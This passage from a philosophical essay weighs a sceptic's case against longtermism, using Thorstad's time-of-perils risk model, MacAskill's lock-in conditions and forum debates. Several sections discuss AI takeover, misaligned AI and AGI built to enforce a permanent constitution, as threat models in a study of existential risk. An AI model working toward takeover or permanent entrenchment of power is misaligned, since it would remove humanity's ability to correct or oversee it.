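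Bracketing suits Melchin's position because it would let her ignore most distant effects but still count a lock-in if she could tell that preventing it was good. But the result depends on how she divides up the consequences. If she divides them by date, the nets are better over the next few decades and she can't tell what is better for the distant future, so bracketing favours the nets. Another way, used in an essay that shared second prize in the 2026 competition, is to divide them by person. She would then ask whether an action is better or worse for each individual, and leave out anyone for whom she can't say. But Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni thinks giving to AMF seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that nobody knows whether the good outweighs the bad. Those people would stay in the calculation, so bracketing would no longer clearly favour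 the nets.

So Melchin also needs a reason to sort consequences by date. Buhler objects that such choices are arbitrary, which was the original complaint about longtermists' estimates. Melchin could reply that time affects the evidence, because researchers can check what a bed net programme did after ten years but not what it will do after 500. That is a reasonable defence, though it supports a gradual loss of confidence more than a sharp cut-off. Some near effects are also unclear, since a programme that saves children starts to change the population at once. Researchers can at least measure how birth rates respond when fewer children die, and revise their view of the programme if the results are bad.

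Melchin could also give up the claim that malaria nets do the most good overall. She finds much of utilitarianism unconvincing and gives priority to people in misery, so she might say that she owes help to people who are suffering now and whom she knows how to help. Long-run consequences would still matter on most moral views, but she would no longer need to show that nets have the best consequences in total.

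## Whether the exception for lock-in holds

Melchin's exception may concede most of what longtermists want. A commenter on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* listed outcomes that could lock in humanity's course within a century: extinction, permanent collapse, and bad values that AI makes permanent. "But these are the main things that longtermists are working on," the commenter wrote, and so could not see how Melchin's view was a criticism of longtermism.

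This is largely right as a reply to her premise about influence. Someone who works only on preventing extinction can accept that ordinary good deeds fade within a century or so and still be a longtermist. The premise counts only against other projects, such as general improvements to institutions, and only where they don't help with a lock-in. But Melchin disagrees with most longtermists about which lock-ins matter, since she would not work to prevent a future of endless Netflix. She also doesn't know how likely the bad lock-ins are, so she has conceded only that some longtermist work might be worthwhile.

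### Whether extinction is bad enough

Another commenter concluded that, given Melchin's values, she was likely to care only about existential risks involving vast suffering, which would exclude extinction. The commenter asked why she was not more interested in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, since a misaligned AI could make such suffering permanent.

Her statements leave the question open. Suppose a year of misery counts ten times as much as a happy year, and an empty world counts as zero. The present world is then better than an empty one only if fewer than one person in eleven is miserable. If she also counts the billions of factory-farmed animals she mentions, they alone could make the present world worse than an empty one.

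Melchin says she would like other people's considered values to prevail, not only her own. In a survey that commenters discussed, only about half of the British respondents and fewer than 40% of the Americans judged extinction to be uniquely bad when asked to think about the very long-term consequences. Opinion is so divided that the survey gives her little reason to change her ranking.

### High risk and a short future

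Even someone who greatly values future people needs to know how many there would be. Longtermists often argue both that the risk of extinction is high and that preventing it would save an enormous future. Melchin told her commenters that these claims are in tension. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out before long anyway, so high risk is "an argument against longtermism, not in favour of it". The future is vast only if humanity reaches existential security, where the risk becomes very low and stays low. She thought this would be very hard to achieve, even for a totalitarian world state, because the state would have to be permanent.

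One commenter answered that the value of the best long-run future is the same whether the chance of extinction before reaching it is 5% or 99.99%. This is true if humanity faces the danger only once, but a danger that returns every century also shortens the future humanity can expect after surviving it once.

Thorstad calculated the size of this effect in the paper *High risk, low reward*. In 2022, a year after Melchin's post, he adapted a working version of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He started from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and in each century there is a chance r that humanity dies out. The expected value of the future is

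v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. If it stayed at that level, the future would be worth 5v. Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but can't change the risk in later centuries. Each term in the sum loses one factor of (1 − r), so the total becomes v/r, or 6v, a gain of v. If the risk were 1% a century, the total would rise from 99v to 100v, which is also a gain of v. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it also makes the rest of the future shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

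Nobody can remove the whole risk of losing a century of human life. If ten billion people would live out their lives in that century, removing a millionth of the risk is worth about 10,000 lives. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, removing that much risk is a better use of money than bed nets only if it costs less than $50 million.

The answer changes if the risk is high now and falls later, an idea known as the "time of perils". Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century. If humanity survives this century, the future is worth 10,000v, including the present century. The chance of surviving is five in six, so the expected value is about 8,333v. Removing this century's risk would raise it to 10,000v, a gain of about 1,667v.

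The dangerous period also has to be short. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how much we would gain by removing this century's risk if the risk stayed at one in six for longer.

| How long the risk stays at one in six | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 17v | 167v | 1,667v |
| 10 centuries | 4v | 33v | 324v |
| 50 centuries | 1v | 1v | 1.2v |

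Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. He considers the hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting together instead of as separate nations. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a united humanity would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as they do. That might make it take the risk 20 times as seriously, but the fall from one in six to one in 10,000 is a factor of 1,667. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad sees no reason to think that a few settlers on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth.

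He deliberately leaves out the argument that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which is the one many longtermists rely on most.

### Risks that humanity faces only once

The commenter who said that Melchin had conceded longtermism also argued that AI and engineered pathogens are risks of a transition. Nuclear war could happen in any year as long as the weapons exist, but very powerful AI arrives only once, and if people come through that safely, the danger may be over. Making such AI safe would require keeping relations among advanced AI systems stable through what would amount to millions of years of strategic interaction. The commenter thought that anyone who could do that would in effect have solved every other coordination problem too, and put the chance of an extremely long future, given survival, at far more than 10%.

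Matthew Rendall makes a similar case in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), a reply to Thorstad. He suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something, such as a benevolent superintelligent AI, will permanently secure humanity's survival. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said the figure was his subjective judgement. The choice greatly affects the value of removing this century's risk. If the alternative is a constant one-in-six risk, that value is about 84v with a 5% chance of the fall to one in 10,000, about 9v with a 0.5% chance, and about 834v with a 50% chance.

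Others are more confident. The EA Forum's topic page *Time of perils* credits Shulman with several reasons to expect the risk to fall, including that aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and that AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A commenter on Thorstad's post gave the same reasons and thought humanity had a more than 50% chance of reaching such a state.

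This argument works only if nearly all the risks fall, though, not just the one from AI. Ord gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI this century, and 8.6% for other man-made dangers such as engineered pandemics. If the danger from AI disappeared after this century but the others stayed at 8.6%, removing this century's risk would gain only about 1.9v. Engineered pathogens are also a less convincing example of a transition, because new methods of making them could keep appearing. Cheap detection and sterilisation might keep up with these methods, but would have to do so in every century.

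Rendall concedes that some danger from AI might persist unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Another commenter doubted that even a fairly well-aligned AI would keep good human values for several million years. Thorstad adds that the risk might fall for a while and then rise again. The risk would also have to be extremely low for the future to last as long as some longtermists imagine. Thorstad observes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years requires a constant risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

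Being unsure of the risk is not enough to support the argument. Removing this century's risk gains v whether the risk is always one in six or always one in 10,000, so someone who can't decide between these views should still expect a gain of v. The expected gain is larger only if the risk might be high now and low later. Melchin is right that a high risk is no argument for longtermism by itself, but a 5% chance of lasting security is not the sort of tiny probability she refuses to act on, so she would have to dispute that estimate.

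### How something other than extinction could last

If people could keep the risk of extinction low for millions of years, they could perhaps make other things last as long. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that several events likely in our lifetimes could have such lasting effects. He requires an effect to depend on events that could easily have gone another way, and to be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining lifetime. It must also predictably change how good the future is, so that somebody today has a reason to favour or oppose it.

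MacAskill's conditions are broader than Melchin's definition of lock-in, which depends on whether humanity can escape. He includes a ruler who could change the system at any time but never wants to, and a contest between the United States and China for lasting dominance, even if the winner's form of government later changed beyond recognition. A people who could not remove their immortal dictator might meet Melchin's definition, but a civilisation that merely kept developing in a direction set by the first dominant power would not.

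MacAskill's main mechanism for lock-in depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He takes the argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal. It then gives the AGI the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it. The AGIs in use may change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts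 of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US constitution.

Every step deals with something that has brought down regimes, such as disloyal soldiers or later generations who read the founding texts differently. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI, so world domination isn't strictly necessary. But the first step assumes that people can give a powerful AI a goal and be sure the AI will keep it, which is the unsolved problem of alignment.

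The other mechanisms would make control easier or remove sources of disruption. Rulers could live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies, or design the next generation to share their values. People might alter their own minds so they could never lose a belief. Once scientists had nothing important left to discover, no new invention would upset the existing order. If a settled star system were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed it first might hold it forever.

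A lock-in might also begin before the technology that completes it exists. Rulers who expect to stay in power for ten years could use them to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. Someone in Melchin's position would then need to influence only the first step, which makes her short horizon less of an obstacle. When MacAskill wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, so such a lock-in could well begin within even the narrowest reading of her window.

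MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the uncertainty over how good the future will be, measured as variance, by about a third. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his judgement rather than the result of a calculation, and it covers changes for the better as well as for the worse.

### Whether extinction is a special case

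He also argues that extinction is less of a special case than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are exactly 50%, the region has a 25% chance of staying empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth 75% less than it seems, provided the civilisations that replaced ours were just as good.

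Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can judge extinction's effects a billion years from now, because a successor species might replace humans. This argument has less force against Melchin's view, because her definition concerns what humanity can escape from, and a successor species would not bring humans back. The successor might also take 100 million years to appear, which is too late to matter to anyone concerned with the next 10,000 years.

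AI takeover is a harder case for people who think that only extinction has lasting effects, a view *Beyond Existential Risk* calls persistence scepticism. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build its own civilisation, which would still have originated with humans. A strict persistence sceptic therefore has no long-term reason to prevent the takeover, since civilisation survives either way. To have such a reason, the sceptic must judge that a future run by AI would be worse than one run by people, and that this difference would last. A sceptic who accepts this can't easily rule out similar judgements about a permanent dictatorship. The paper adds that a lock-in of values, institutions or resources this century is at least as likely as extinction.

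Melchin is not a strict persistence sceptic, because her exception covers any inescapable outcome. But she would still need to know which lock-ins people can influence. David Manheim, in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025), argues that preventing extinction is far easier than improving the futures in which humanity survives. He says researchers have identified the most plausible ways for humanity to die out and at least some ways of avoiding them. By contrast, he argues, the range of possible futures is open-ended, and an action that helps in some would probably do harm in others.

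Two commenters replied that technology could change this. One argued that powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals could determine the far future in a way their makers could predict. The other expected people to get better at designing institutions that perpetuate themselves. Manheim answered that the first argument was a case for work on alignment, which most people would regard as closer to preventing existential risk. That is a fair answer about what to fund, but in giving it Manheim concedes that an AI's goals could have lasting effects.

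His contrast is also less sharp than it appears. A reader pointed out that, according to the review he cites, human extinction would require events that are very rare in history or unprecedented. Efforts to prevent man-made extinction have no track record of success, and neither do efforts to improve the next million years.

Michelle Hutchinson took up the question again in May 2026, in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She had noticed longtermists turning towards dangers such as an extreme concentration of power, and wasn't sure they were right to. In her view, most effects fade over years or centuries, while preventing extinction matters indefinitely. AGI might allow a dictator to live forever, but new technology has often unseated the powerful, and AGI would bring a lot of it at once. She also distrusted her own intuition, because a world with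 superintelligent AI might be so unfamiliar that the past is a poor guide to what would last.

MacAskill replied that he put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at less than 1%, and the chance of an event by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%. He added that cluelessness lowers the second figure if the effect must also be predictable, but not enough to bring it down to the first. The first figure is so low partly because he expects the human species to survive most AI takeovers. Supporting all of present civilisation would take about one part in 10 trillion of the Solar System's resources, so even an AI that cared very slightly about humans would have enough resources to keep some alive.

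Ben Millwood, another commenter, questioned whether preventing extinction has lasting effects. If the risk of extinction stays high, saving humanity this decade only delays extinction, as in Thorstad's calculation. Most people who expect the risk to fall appeal to something like space settlement, but settlement could preserve ideas and social structures just as it would preserve the species. He accepted that someone might still reasonably expect only survival to last.

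A lasting outcome doesn't guarantee that anyone's contribution to it lasts. Vasco Grilo argued that even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens were permanent, the campaign for it might only have brought it forward by 3 to 10 years, because the ban would have come eventually. The same could be true of a campaign for a better AI constitution if other people would have secured the same terms before anyone made them permanent, but not if the first version became final and nobody else was going to change it in time.

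MacAskill's figure of more than 50% is too broad for Melchin's question, because it includes events that would improve the future and events that would make a magnificent future merely pleasant. She needs the probability of a lock-in about as bad as the present world or worse, and an estimate of how much anyone could reduce that probability. Neither MacAskill nor Hutchinson gives those figures.
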